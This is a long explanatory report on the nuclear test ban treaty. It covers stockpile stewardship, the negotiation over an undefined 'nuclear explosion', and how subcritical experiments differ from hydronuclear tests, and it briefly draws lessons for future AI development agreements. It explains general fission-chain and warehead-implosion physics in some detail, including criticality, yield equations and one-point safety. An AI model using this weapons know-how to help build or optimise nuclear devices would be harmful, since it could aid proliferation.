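# Subcritical experiments and stockpile stewardship: permitted research under nuclear test bans, and what it implies for AI agreements

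## What does the nuclear test ban forbid, and how are weapons maintained without tests?

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) bans all nuclear explosions, military or civilian. The United Nations General Assembly adopted it on 10 September 1996, and governments began signing it two weeks later. It has never entered into force, but nuclear testing has nearly stopped. The CTBTO (2026), the Vienna organisation preparing to run the treaty, counts tests on ten occasions since 1996, compared with more than 2,000 tests in the five decades before. North Korea tested on six of those occasions, and India and Pakistan tested on the other four, in 1998.

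The older nuclear powers still want to know whether their warheads work, so they rely on inspection, computer simulation and laboratory experiments. The United States calls this work stockpile stewardship. It includes subcritical experiments, in which chemical explosives compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction. The US government holds that the treaty allows these experiments, and Russia has reportedly carried them out too, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2016).

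### The ban and the treaties before it

Article I of the test ban treaty, reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), bars each party from conducting "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". Each party must also prevent such explosions anywhere under its jurisdiction or control, and may not cause, encourage or take part in one elsewhere. The words "any other" cover blasts for civilian purposes such as excavation. The article sets no minimum size, and the treaty does not define a nuclear explosion.

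Three earlier treaties restricted nuclear explosions but did not ban them all. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which followed worldwide protest over radioactive fallout, forbade nuclear explosions in the air, under water and in space, leaving only underground tests. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 forbade underground weapons tests above 150 kilotons, equal to 150,000 tons of TNT and about ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. The Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty of 1976 extended this limit to civilian explosions.

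President Carter did not press for ratification of the last two because he preferred to negotiate a complete ban. According to the Congressional Research Service, he pulled back when a ban seemed near, yielding to arguments that the United States needed more tests to keep its existing weapons reliable and to develop new ones. The reliability argument continued after the Cold War, and stockpile stewardship is largely a response to it.

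### Why the treaty is not in force

The treaty takes effect 180 days after all 44 states on a named list have ratified it. Reaching Critical Will's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* explains that these were the members of the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva body that negotiated the text, with nuclear power or research reactors. Any one of them can hold up the treaty indefinitely, and nine are doing so. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States have signed but have no ratification in force. India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed.

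Support elsewhere is close to universal and still growing. Tonga signed and ratified the treaty on 7 July 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* page, and the CTBTO counted 188 signatures and 179 ratifications that month. The Russian daily Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) gave the same figure for ratifications in early September. Among the 44 listed states, however, ratifications fell from 36 in August 2016 to 35 in 2026, while the total rose from 164 to 179.

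In October 2023 the State Duma, the lower house of the Russian parliament, withdrew Russia's ratification of the test ban treaty. Mukhatzhanova and Alvira (2026) report in *Nuclear Testing* that Russian officials justified the step by pointing out that Washington had still not ratified after over twenty years. They added that Russia was prepared to resume testing if the Americans did. Russia remains a signatory and has kept its national laws for carrying out the treaty.

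The US Senate rejected the CTBT on 13 October 1999, with 48 votes for and 51 against. Approval needed a two-thirds majority. President Clinton had sent the treaty to the Senate two years earlier. President Obama promised in 2009 to pursue ratification "immediately and aggressively" but never brought the treaty to a vote. In 2025 the United States cast the only vote against a resolution on the CTBT in a UN General Assembly committee, explaining that it was not currently pursuing ratification.

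The treaty is not yet in force, but more than 90 percent of the 337 planned facilities in its worldwide detection network, the International Monitoring System (IMS), are already operating. Inspections at the site of a suspected explosion cannot begin until the treaty enters into force.

### Restraint by moratorium

In the meantime, restraint depends mainly on national moratoria, in which states declare a halt to their own nuclear test explosions. The Soviet Union began one in October 1990. In the United States, Congress pushed for a halt and passed a law that President George H. W. Bush signed on 2 October 1992. The law banned tests until July 1993, set conditions on any that followed, and banned them altogether after September 1996 unless another country tested. President Clinton extended the halt several times and announced in January 1995 that it would last until a test-ban treaty entered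 into force, provided that governments signed one by the end of September 1996. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, which triggered the law's exception, and the American halt has been presidential policy since then.

Mukhatzhanova and Alvira list voluntary moratoria on nuclear testing in all five states that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises as nuclear powers: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. India and Pakistan have observed their own since 1998, and North Korea announced one in 2018.

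A government can end its testing moratorium immediately and without consulting other countries. In October 2025 President Trump directed the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries, and for some time nobody outside the administration could tell whether he meant explosive tests or missile flights. Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, an episode of their arms control podcast, that the Department of Energy, not the Pentagon, is responsible for such testing and carries it out "all the time in lots of different ways". ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA budget increase driven by weapons activities, no nuclear testing line item* (2026) reported that the department's 2027 budget request contains no line for nuclear testing. This suggests that a return to explosive testing was not close when officials drew up the request.

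The announcement still did damage. Lederer (2026) reports in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* that Washington and Moscow both threatened in late 2025 to resume testing. Trump also accused Russia and China of already testing, which both deny. On 24 September 2026, exactly thirty years after the treaty opened for signature, the Russian foreign ministry called American statements about test preparations a threat to the existing moratorium, according to the state news agency RIA Novosti's *МИД прокомментировал заявления США о подготовке к ядерным испытаниям* (2026).

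### Fission, criticality and yield

A nuclear weapon's explosion begins with fission, the splitting of heavy atomic nuclei. When a neutron strikes a nucleus of plutonium-239 or uranium-235, the nucleus can split in two, releasing energy and usually two or three more neutrons. Those neutrons may split other nuclei, which release more neutrons in turn, creating a chain reaction. But many neutrons cause no fission, because they escape through the surface of the metal or are absorbed by nuclei that don't split.

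Whether the chain reaction grows depends on *k*, the average number of neutrons from one fission that cause another fission.

- Below 1, each generation of fissions is smaller than the last and the chain dies out. The material is subcritical. Some fission still takes place: at *k* = 0.9, one initial fission leads on average to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 fissions in all, and then the chain stops.
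- At exactly 1 the reaction holds steady, as in a power reactor. The material is critical.
- Above 1 the material is supercritical and the reaction grows exponentially. At *k* = 2, eighty doublings bring a single fission to about 1.2 × 10²⁴, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of plutonium. A generation in dense metal lasts around a hundred-millionth of a second, so the eighty doublings take less than a millionth of a second.

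The value of *k* depends on the material's mass, shape, density and surroundings. Compression raises *k* because a neutron is more likely to hit a nucleus on its way out of denser metal. A piece of plutonium that is subcritical on a workbench can therefore become supercritical when explosives compress it enough.

Yield is the nuclear energy a weapon or experiment releases, given as the mass of TNT that would release the same energy. By the comparison above, the Hiroshima bomb yielded about 15 kilotons.

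### What is in a warhead, and how it ages

A modern thermonuclear warhead has two stages. The first, the primary, has a plutonium core, called the pit, surrounded by chemical high explosive. The explosive drives the pit inward until it is supercritical. Energy from the primary then sets off the secondary, where the fusion of light nuclei and further fission supply most of the yield. The Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, its budget request to Congress, divides the production work the same way, listing plutonium and high explosives under the primary and uranium and lithium under the secondary.

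These parts deteriorate with age. High explosives degrade chemically, electronics fail, and plutonium's radioactive decay slowly damages the metal. Warheads also contain tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. Half of it decays in about twelve years, so technicians have to replenish it on a schedule. The United States last tested a nuclear weapon in 1992, so its laboratories must assess decades-old components without detonating a weapon.

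New parts made to replace old ones may differ slightly from those in the design that passed its tests, because the Department of Energy has given up some of the original manufacturing processes as hazardous and has not used others for more than thirty years. Somebody then has to decide whether the difference matters.

### Stockpile stewardship

Clinton explained the trade-off behind stewardship when he extended the testing moratorium in July 1993. He acknowledged that more tests would offer some advantages for safety and reliability, but judged that they would do more harm by leading other countries to resume testing and setting back American efforts against the spread of nuclear weapons. He called the existing weapons safe and reliable, and promised to "explore other means of maintaining our confidence" in them.

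Maintaining warheads without nuclear tests starts with surveillance. Technicians withdraw sample warheads from the stockpile, take them apart and look for corrosion, cracks and other changes. When they find a defect, scientists use computer simulations to estimate how a warhead with that defect would perform. They can check the simulations against records of past explosions. The United States has an unusually large collection of these records because it carried out 1,030 nuclear tests.

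Experiments without nuclear yield fill gaps in those records. At Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, two X-ray machines photograph mock implosions from different directions. A gas gun in Nevada fires projectiles at plutonium samples to measure how the metal responds to shock. The National Ignition Facility, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, uses lasers to compress very small targets. Subcritical experiments combine plutonium and high explosive underground in Nevada. The United States conducted 28 between 1997 and August 2014.

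Each year, the directors of the three weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, use this work to assess whether the warheads in their care remain safe and reliable and whether resolving any problem would require a nuclear test. The commander of US nuclear forces makes a separate assessment. They send their assessments to the secretaries of energy and defence, who pass them to the president with their own conclusions. Clinton introduced the procedure in 1995 as a condition of his support for a complete ban, and Congress later wrote it into law.

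People disputed from early on whether such a system could permanently replace testing. A National Academy of Sciences panel concluded in 2002 that the United States had the technical means to maintain confidence in its existing weapons without periodic tests. Five years later, Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice supported the moratorium but declined to guarantee it, because the laboratories might one day find a fault in a critical warhead that they could not diagnose or repair without a test. The two positions are compatible, since the panel was describing the laboratories' abilities and Rice was only declining to promise that they could solve every future problem. No fault has led to a test since 1992. That counts in favour of stewardship, though the people who judge the arsenal also design it and receive the money to maintain it.

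The money is considerable. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy in charge of the stockpile, has about 60,000 people at its laboratories, plants and other sites. Congress gave its Weapons Activities account $20.38 billion for the 2026 fiscal year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026). A 2025 law added $3.89 billion, most of it for use in the same year. The regular 2016 figure was $8.85 billion, so the account has more than doubled in a decade, before inflation. For 2027 the agency requested $27.44 billion, which Congress had not yet enacted in mid-July 2026. Four programmes make up most of the request:

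| Programme | Main work | 2026 enacted ($bn) | 2027 request ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production Modernization | Factories and equipment for warhead materials and parts | 5.33 | 8.79 |
| Stockpile Management | Maintaining, modernising and dismantling warheads | 5.91 | 6.46 |
| Infrastructure and Operations | Upkeep and running of the sites | 3.35 | 4.76 |
| Stockpile Research, Technology, and Engineering | Design, certification, subcritical experiments and studies of plutonium ageing | 3.31 | 4.57 |

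The research that replaces testing is the smallest of the four spending categories. The largest and fastest-growing category pays for production, including the capacity to make 80 new pits a year as close to 2030 as possible. The agency is also running seven warhead modernisation programmes at once.

People drafting agreements to halt the development of the most capable AI models study this case because they face a similar problem. Developers would still need to correct harmful behaviour in existing models and test what those models can do, and both tasks can resemble the banned work. The nuclear case provides three decades of evidence on how governments separate permitted research from banned research, how they use what is permitted, and how they argue over whether others have broken the ban.

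## Why does the treaty not define a nuclear explosion?

The governments that negotiated the CTBT deliberately left "nuclear explosion" undefined, though their reasons changed. In 1994 four of the five recognised nuclear powers wanted the term left open so that they could keep setting off very small nuclear explosions. By mid-1996 all five had publicly given up such explosions, and the United States later defended the lack of a definition as protection against loopholes.

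The talks ran from January 1994 to August 1996 in the Conference on Disarmament, where any member can block a decision. The fullest account is Rebecca Johnson's *Unfinished Business* (2009). Johnson followed the talks in Geneva for a consortium of British non-governmental organisations and had earlier coordinated Greenpeace's campaign for a test ban, so she was well informed but not neutral. Specialists saw early on that a definition would be awkward. Annette Schaper's chapter in Arnett's *Implementing the Comprehensive Test Ban* (1994) is titled "The problem of definition: Just what is a nuclear weapon test?"

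### General words or written exceptions

The simplest way to write the treaty's scope, the part that states what it forbids, was to ban nuclear explosions in general terms, as the Limited Test Ban Treaty had done in 1963, and say no more. The United States favoured this from the start. Russia wanted to reuse the 1963 treaty's list of forbidden environments and add "underground", which made other delegations suspect a loophole for explosions inside sealed structures. China proposed to ban any weapon test explosion "which releases nuclear energy", but wanted to keep a right to civilian explosions.

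Some states without nuclear weapons wanted a wider ban. Indonesia wanted the treaty to cover computer simulation and laboratory work too, so it objected to the word "explosion". Germany and Sweden wanted to forbid preparations for a test. Opponents replied that preparations would be hard to define and expensive to check. The United States also opposed forbidding preparations because it wanted to remain able to resume testing if it ever withdrew, according to the *Article I* section of the article-by-article analysis that Clinton sent to the Senate with the treaty.

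Britain and France drafted a general ban with an exception that would have let nuclear powers test the safety of their weapons "in exceptional circumstances". France suggested one such test every five or ten years. The two countries argued that they had few types of warhead, whereas the United States and Russia had many and could retire a doubtful one. The other three nuclear powers opposed the exception because nobody could verify that a state was not using a safety test to improve a design. All the states without nuclear weapons opposed it too. India and Pakistan said, in effect, that a government with an unsafe weapon should get rid of it.

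British ministers seemed unsure of their own position. In June 1994 one told parliament that the government now aimed to use alternatives to testing, and shortly afterwards another denied that Britain had ever asked for safety tests to be exempted from the ban. Johnson suspects that the government had already decided it could do without safety tests and maintained its proposal to exempt them to slow the talks or to have something to trade.

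Both countries dropped the exception on 6 April 1995, at the conference's last full session before governments met in New York to decide whether to extend the NPT. The concession was well timed, because many states without nuclear weapons saw progress on a test ban as a measure of the nuclear powers' good faith under that treaty. Although Britain no longer sought a written exception, its ambassador, Michael Weston, said the scope article should not be read as preventing nuclear powers from keeping their weapons safe and reliable.

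### The private talks on "activities not prohibited"

Weston was probably referring to talks among the five nuclear powers about "activities not prohibited", meaning the experiments that each could continue under a ban that sounded complete. The main candidates were hydronuclear tests, which are explosive experiments that go slightly supercritical.

The plan depended on leaving the treaty text vague. Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, described it in *The Role of Hydronuclear Tests and Other Low-Yield Nuclear Explosions* (1995), while the talks were still going on. The five nuclear-weapon states would first agree on what the ban did not cover, and the chairman of the conference would then read their understanding into the negotiating record as the authoritative interpretation. Cochran and Paine pointed out that this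 interpretation would not bind other governments if they objected at that moment.

The five never got that far, because they could not agree on a number. They did not discuss their figures openly in the conference, but Johnson gives those that circulated at the time:

| Nuclear power | Largest yield it reportedly wanted to allow | Multiple of the US figure |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.8 kg (4 lb) | 1 |
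| Britain | about 45 kg | 25 |
| Russia | 10 tons | about 5,600 |
| France | 100–300 tons | about 56,000–167,000 |
| China | perhaps 500 tons, if there had to be a threshold | about 280,000 |

The American figure came from a safety rule. US designers call a warhead "one-point safe" if an accidental detonation at a single point in its chemical explosive has less than a one-in-a-million chance of producing a nuclear yield above 4 lb. The US government treated a yield this small as a margin of error and called it zero. The other figures partly reflected what each country's scientists could not yet do. France had not perfected its computer simulations and wanted larger experiments to provide data for them. China believed a limit of a few kilograms would help only the United States, which had the best instruments and the most past results to compare with.

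Johnson thinks the five nuclear-weapon states could have won their exemption if they had agreed on a low yield limit in 1994. Many delegations were then willing to tolerate hydronuclear tests in return for a treaty before the NPT conference, but a year later they no longer were.

American officials were also divided. Some had argued in 1993 for a treaty that allowed tests up to 1 kiloton. In January 1995 the White House withdrew an unpopular proposal that would have let states leave the treaty easily after ten years. According to Cochran and Paine, it secretly promised the military in exchange that the question of a threshold could be reopened after the NPT conference. Later events fit this account. The conference made the NPT permanent on 11 May 1995, and within weeks the Defense Department and the Joint Chiefs of Staff were pressing for a limit of 500 tons. Robert Bell, the arms control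 director at the National Security Council, supported them, apparently hoping that a high limit would end the dispute among the five nuclear powers. The Department of Energy and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency opposed the limit.

A 500-ton limit would have allowed far more than safety checks. Cochran and Paine wrote that weapon scientists can study fusion at yields of 100 to 200 tons, which lets them partly test a new design for the primary of a thermonuclear warhead.

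### India's definition and Australia's general ban

By June 1995 other delegations were complaining that the nuclear powers had "privatised" the question of scope. Jaap Ramaker, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the working group on legal matters, scheduled a debate on it for 27 June. At that debate, India proposed the only draft that tried to define in physical terms what the treaty would ban.

India's draft banned nuclear explosions and also "any release of nuclear energy" caused by assembling or compressing fissile or fusion material "by chemical explosive or other means". Australia had introduced its own draft in March. That draft did not explain any of its terms, and its general wording later became Article I word for word. The Acronym Institute's report *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1995) prints both drafts.

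India had adapted its wording from Cochran and Paine, and its changes caused much of the trouble. Cochran and Paine had proposed to ban only a "deliberate" release of energy, and only where chemical explosives or propellants caused the compression, with a bracketed space for a minimum number of grams. India's phrase "or other means" could be taken to include lasers, and so to forbid laboratory fusion research, which interested India. India also left out the minimum, so a literal reading would have banned subcritical experiments too, since even subcritical plutonium releases some fission energy. India also asked each state to prevent explosions "under or beyond its jurisdiction or control", but no government can promise what will happen on another country's territory.

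Critics also made the weak objection that the draft left room for civilian explosions, because its first words mentioned only weapon and test explosions. The second half of the definition would have covered a civilian nuclear device, which also works by assembling or compressing fissile material.

Better drafting could have fixed most of these faults, and India offered to revise the text, but British, Australian and German diplomats ridiculed the text instead. Johnson reports that neither Western delegations nor Western campaigners replied to the offer, because they preferred to gather support for the Australian wording and settle its meaning separately. Not all the non-aligned states supported India either. Once the United States, France and Britain announced that they would accept a ban with no threshold, few delegations still saw a need for a definition.

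### What the non-aligned states objected to

Many of the conference's non-aligned members worked together as the Group of 21. In a statement at the end of June 1995, the group rejected testing below any threshold and "for any reason", including the safety and reliability of existing weapons. It wanted the treaty to stop nuclear powers from improving their arsenals, as well as to stop new countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, and low-yield tests would have let those improvements continue. The concern had just become more pressing because China had exploded a bomb four days after the NPT became permanent, and on 13 June President Chirac had announced up to eight French tests.

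The group also objected to inequality. Miguel Marín Bosch, the Mexican ambassador who had chaired the talks in 1994, said that advanced countries tend to outgrow a weapon or an activity and then ban it for everyone else. Egypt and Iran worried about their own region, because some scientists outside government believed that Israel could already carry out hydronuclear tests in a laboratory and would benefit from an exemption.

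The non-aligned states got a sentence about weapons development in the treaty's preamble. The Acronym Institute reported that France, Britain and the United States refused to name limits on weapons development as an aim of the treaty, but reluctantly agreed to describe them as one of its effects. The preamble therefore recognises that ending nuclear explosions will constrain the improvement of nuclear weapons, but it does not oblige any state to stop improving them by other means.

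### How publicity ended the search for a threshold

The private understanding could work only if the other states at the conference did not object. Cochran and Paine published the five powers' reported positions in April 1995, and Johnson's group circulated details of the American debate among diplomats in Geneva. On 18 June the US defence secretary, William Perry, confirmed that the government was considering limits from zero up to several hundred tons. The Group of 21 then objected in its June statement, citing "recent reports about discussions among the nuclear-weapon States on a threshold". Because the group had objected in advance, a chairman's statement could no longer settle the matter quietly.

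Pressure on Clinton grew over the summer. American campaigners persuaded 137 members of Congress, 24 of them senators, to sign letters asking for a ban with no threshold, and collected more than 35,000 letters and messages from the public in under two months. On 4 August JASON, a group of senior scientists advising the Department of Energy from outside, reported that explosions below a kiloton would do little to keep the stockpile safe. Shoppers in several countries were boycotting French wine over France's planned tests in the Pacific. On 10 August France announced its support for a complete ban, and the next day Clinton committed the United States to "a true zero yield ban".

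Johnson, who had campaigned for the zero limit, gives public protest most of the credit for it, but parts of her own account point to other causes. France could accept zero because its last series of full-scale tests would supply the data it had wanted from smaller ones. The United States had run out of workable compromises. According to the Acronym Institute, China would not accept the American definition of zero as 4 lb, which left a choice between a real zero and a much higher limit. Clinton also reassured the weapons laboratories with six "safeguards", including a well-funded stewardship programme, a continued ability to resume testing, and a declared right to leave the treaty if a critical warhead could no longer be certified without a test. Publicity probably mattered most in ruling out the higher limit. Without it, the Pentagon's 500 tons might have looked like an acceptable compromise.

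### Where the zero-yield standard is written down

The agreed meaning of the ban appears in statements by the five governments and not in the treaty. Johnson records them:

- **France**, 10 August 1995: it envisaged a "truly comprehensive prohibition" and accepted the Australian text. When an interviewer asked a foreign ministry spokesman the day before whether this ruled out hydronuclear tests, he answered "zero".
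- **United States**, 11 August 1995: Clinton announced a "true zero yield" ban and quoted the Australian wording.
- **Britain**, September 1995: the treaty should permit no weapon test explosion involving "any release of nuclear energy, no matter how small".
- **China**, March 1996: it welcomed the other powers' move to a ban without a threshold and withdrew its own phrase about the release of nuclear energy, since everyone now seemed to read the Australian text as zero yield.
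- **Russia**, 14 May 1996: it accepted a permanent ban on every nuclear explosion "without any 'thresholds'". President Yeltsin had already endorsed the idea beside Clinton the previous October.

The US analysis of *Article I* shows how the United States reconciled zero yield with continued experiments. It states that the article prohibits "only nuclear explosions, not all activities involving a release of nuclear energy", and gives examples of work that remains legal, including computer modelling, pulsed reactors, laser fusion and subcritical experiments. It offers no general rule for telling an explosion from a mere release of energy. A 2011 State Department fact sheet, which the Congressional Research Service quotes, gives such a rule, stating that the treaty bans any explosion that produces "a self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction of any kind". On this reading, "zero yield" allows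 some release of nuclear energy, and an explosive experiment is legal if the plutonium stays subcritical throughout.

The analysis also asserts that all the negotiating parties understood that such experiments would continue. The chronology supports this. The Department of Energy announced its plans for subcritical experiments in Nevada at the end of 1995, more than half a year before the text was final, so the states that later voted for the treaty had time to learn of them. India objected, and in January 1996 it demanded that the treaty leave no loophole for weapons development by explosive or non-explosive means. It also wanted a timetable for eliminating all nuclear weapons. When it got neither, it vetoed the treaty in Geneva. Australia then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3.

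### Was it wise to leave the definition out?

The State Department argues that a technical list of permitted and forbidden activities would have created loopholes. Weapons laboratories would have had a reason to work right up to the stated limit and to argue that anything missing from the list was legal. A numerical limit would also have revealed something about weapon design, as the figures in the private talks did. France's, for example, showed roughly which data its simulations lacked. The general wording was also practical, because the five powers had spent more than a year failing to agree on a number and could all accept it without reopening that argument.

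The best evidence against this sentence also comes from its history. When Australia introduced its draft in March 1995, delegations thought the wording broad enough to allow low-yield tests, according to the Acronym Institute. By the autumn, they read the same words as forbidding such tests. A government could return to the earlier reading without contradicting the treaty, although it would have to contradict its own public statements.

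According to the Congressional Research Service, opponents of ratification in the United States argue that the treaty fails to define what it bans, and that Russia regards hydronuclear tests as permitted and has carried them out. The congressionally appointed Commission on the Strategic Posture of the United States considered the same problem in 2009. The Daily Signal, an outlet of the conservative Heritage Foundation, reported that some of the commission's members believed countries with a different reading of the treaty might conduct tests with yields of hundreds of tons.

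In May 1996 Russia renounced thresholds of any size, which is difficult to reconcile with a limit of hundreds of tons. The claim about hydronuclear tests is harder to dismiss. Russia accepted a ban on all nuclear *explosions*, and a government could sincerely accept such a ban while believing that a release of energy equivalent to a few kilograms of TNT is not an explosion. The United States held that view until August 1995.

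Supporters of the treaty answer this objection directly by citing Stephen Ledogar, the chief American negotiator, who told the Senate in 1999 that Russia had agreed to ban "experiments which do produce a nuclear yield". Ledogar was in a position to know, but he was describing an exchange among the five powers, and his government wanted the Senate to approve the treaty. His testimony is good evidence that the Russians understood in 1996 what zero yield meant, though it cannot bind a later Russian government as a written definition would.

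The Arms Control Association, an American group that favours the treaty, also relies on evidence outside the text, deriving the zero-yield reading from the negotiating record. When American officials accused Russia in 2019 of breaking the zero-yield standard, the association's *U.S. Claims of Illegal Russian Nuclear Testing* urged the treaty's members to reaffirm that the ban covers explosions of any yield.

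Members of the strategic posture commission disagreed about whether the Senate should approve the treaty, but they unanimously recommended that the five powers first agree on a "clear and precise definition of banned and permitted test activity". The State Department responded in 2011 with its fact sheet and a collection of past statements by leaders and diplomats from all five countries. The Daily Signal objected that an American assertion about the treaty's meaning is not an agreement among the five. That is correct, although each government did make the quoted commitments publicly and in its own words. To agree on a definition, the five would have to return to the subject on which their private talks broke down in 1995.

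## How does a subcritical experiment differ from a very small nuclear test?

An explosive experiment on plutonium breaks the zero-yield standard if the metal goes supercritical for even a fraction of a microsecond. Subcritical and supercritical experiments work in much the same way, using chemical explosive to squeeze plutonium in a sealed chamber underground, but the supercritical ones usually produce far more fissions. The largest hydronuclear test, as American negotiators defined it, releases about 20 billion times as much nuclear energy as an ordinary subcritical experiment can.

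### What happens in an experiment

The United States runs its subcritical experiments at its old nuclear test site in Nevada, in tunnels called the Principal Underground Laboratory for Subcritical Experimentation (PULSE). Scientists at Los Alamos or Livermore design each experiment. Crews lower a six-foot vessel 1,000 feet underground, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory, and the experiment takes place in a mined chamber called the zero room. The vessel confines the radioactive debris so crews can reuse the room, according to a Nevada National Security Site fact sheet.

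When the explosive detonates, it compresses the plutonium, which then expands and breaks apart. An X-ray system called Cygnus takes at least two pictures of the shocked metal at different moments. Researchers then compare the results with their computer models and with records of nuclear tests from before 1992.

The laboratories also photograph mock implosions in which another material replaces plutonium. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, explains in *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2026) how these differ from subcritical experiments. The substitute material cannot sustain a chain reaction, so the mock implosions are safe at any compression, but they yield no direct data on plutonium. A subcritical experiment subjects plutonium itself to the same kind of compression.

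### Why a small excess matters so much

The number of neutrons in the metal changes throughout the shot. De Troullioud de Lanversin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning inference of fission yields from gamma spectroscopy*, describe the change with a standard equation:

dN/dt = α(t) N(t)

*N* is the number of neutrons at time *t*, and α is their net growth rate. To calculate α, take the neutrons that fission adds each second, subtract those that escape or that nuclei absorb, and divide by the number present. The plutonium is supercritical when α is positive and subcritical when it is negative. α is roughly (*k* − 1)/τ, where *k* is the number of new fissions that each fission causes and τ is the time between one generation of fissions and the next. In dense plutonium, τ is about a hundred-millionth of a second.

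While α stays constant, the solution is *N*(*t*) = *N*(0)e^(α*t*), which is exponential growth or decay. Over one microsecond, or about 100 generations, the results look like this:

- At *k* = 0.8, α is −20 million per second. The neutron population shrinks by a factor of about 485 million, so the chain has died out.
- At *k* = 1.1, α is +10 million per second, and the population grows about 22,000 times.
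- At *k* = 1.2, α is +20 million per second, and the population grows about 485 million times.

Going from 1.1 to 1.2 raises *k* by less than a tenth and multiplies the final number of neutrons by 22,000.

During a shot, α starts below zero, rises as the explosive compresses the metal, peaks at the greatest compression and falls again as the metal expands. It briefly exceeds zero in a supercritical test but stays below zero throughout a subcritical experiment.

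Adding up all the fissions gives the yield:

Y ≈ E · F₀ · ∫₀ᵀ exp( ∫₀ᵗ α(t′) dt′ ) dt

Here *E* is the energy from one fission, *F*₀ is the rate of fission at the start, and *T* is the time at which the reaction has effectively stopped. The yield depends on how many fissions occur at the start and how far the chain reaction multiplies them. Because α is in the exponent, the yield grows greatly if α rises slightly higher above zero or stays there slightly longer. This made the yields of hydronuclear tests hard to predict, and a test could release far more energy than its designers intended.

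### The gap of 20 billion

*Transparency Measures for Subcritical Experiments Under the CTBT* (Jones and von Hippel, 1997) quantifies the difference by estimating how much radiation a genuine subcritical experiment could emit. The estimate is deliberately high because it assumes that a piece of plutonium reaches exactly *k* = 1 and stays there for a full microsecond. In a real experiment, *k* could not stay at 1, because it rises to a peak and then falls.

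Plutonium emits a few neutrons through spontaneous fission. If one such fission occurs just as the metal reaches *k* = 1, it leads to 100 fissions over 100 generations, and the yield is less than a trillionth of a gram of TNT. Jones and von Hippel then simulated adding a commercial neutron generator half a metre away, firing 100 million neutrons at the right instant. This produced 15 million fissions, equal to 90 billionths of a gram of TNT. With a smaller piece of plutonium and a more realistic *k* of 0.8, the yield fell to 2.3 billionths of a gram.

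A hydronuclear test at the limit of 4 lb (1.8 kg) of TNT equivalent needs about 3 × 10¹⁷ fissions. Its yield is 20 billion times that of a subcritical experiment, which releases the equivalent of 0.09 micrograms of TNT.

That ratio assumes an ordinary neutron generator. Certain pulsed reactors could deliver up to a million times as many neutrons in a microsecond, and the yield would rise in proportion without any change in *k*. Jones and von Hippel thought American regulators were unlikely to license such a reactor for this purpose, but that another country might use one.

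### When yield and criticality come apart

Fusion can also supply extra neutrons. Chemical explosives can compress a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, until some of the nuclei fuse and release neutrons. Russian scientists described such experiments at a 1992 conference at Chelyabinsk-70, a Russian weapons laboratory. They reported up to 10 trillion fusion reactions per shot, which release as much energy as 6 milligrams of TNT. American laboratories have done similar work, and some people argue that the treaty permits it as a kind of subcritical experiment.

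Jones and von Hippel calculated that if those 10 trillion reactions took place inside a plutonium shell with *k* = 0.8, the fusion neutrons would cause 25 trillion fissions. Including the fusion energy, the yield would be 162 milligrams, nearly two million times the yield of a shot with an ordinary neutron generator. A simple device would probably produce fewer fusion reactions, so the actual yield may be much lower. In either case, the plutonium would be subcritical the whole time, and the chain reaction would die out once the supply of neutrons stopped.

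| Experiment | Yield (TNT equivalent) | State of the plutonium |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium's own neutrons only, *k* held at 1 | under 1 trillionth of a gram | Upper limit for subcritical |
| Neutron generator, *k* = 0.8 | 2.3 billionths of a gram | Subcritical |
| Neutron generator, *k* held at 1 | 0.09 micrograms | Upper limit for subcritical |
| Fusion without plutonium | 6 milligrams | No plutonium |
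| Fusion inside plutonium, *k* = 0.8 | 162 milligrams | Subcritical |
| Largest hydronuclear test | 1.8 kilograms | Supercritical |

A forbidden experiment can also release far less energy than a permitted one. If a single fission starts a chain in plutonium that stays at *k* = 1.1 for one microsecond, the equation gives roughly 220,000 fissions, which release the energy of a little over a billionth of a gram of TNT. The zero-yield standard forbids this experiment because it goes supercritical, even though it releases about 100 million times less energy than the permitted one with fusion inside. Judging the two experiments by yield alone would therefore reverse their legal status. In practice, this ambiguity is confined to very small yields. Few laboratories would run a supercritical experiment to release so little energy, and a yield of many grams would be strong evidence of a supercritical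 test.

### What hydronuclear tests were for

American scientists ran their main hydronuclear series between 1958 and 1961, during an earlier moratorium on nuclear testing. Los Alamos carried out 35 of these experiments to learn whether its warheads were one-point safe. The largest released about as much energy as 0.4 lb (0.2 kg) of TNT. The experiments revealed safety problems in some warheads. The government kept them secret and did not regard them as breaking its moratorium. Experimenting just below an undefined limit therefore predates the CTBT by more than three decades.

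The Soviet Union had a programme too. The Russian weapons laboratory at Sarov has reported 89 Soviet hydronuclear experiments.

What designers can learn from a test depends heavily on its yield. Besides checking one-point safety, a test with a yield of a few pounds shows how far a warhead's plutonium goes beyond criticality. It reveals almost nothing about fusion, which takes at least 50,000 times as much yield by Cochran and Paine's figures. To keep a real primary's yield that low, experimenters must also remove or replace much of its fissile material, so the device they test differs from the one in the stockpile. For this reason, JASON was not persuaded in 1995 that hydronuclear tests could detect small changes in the performance of existing weapons.

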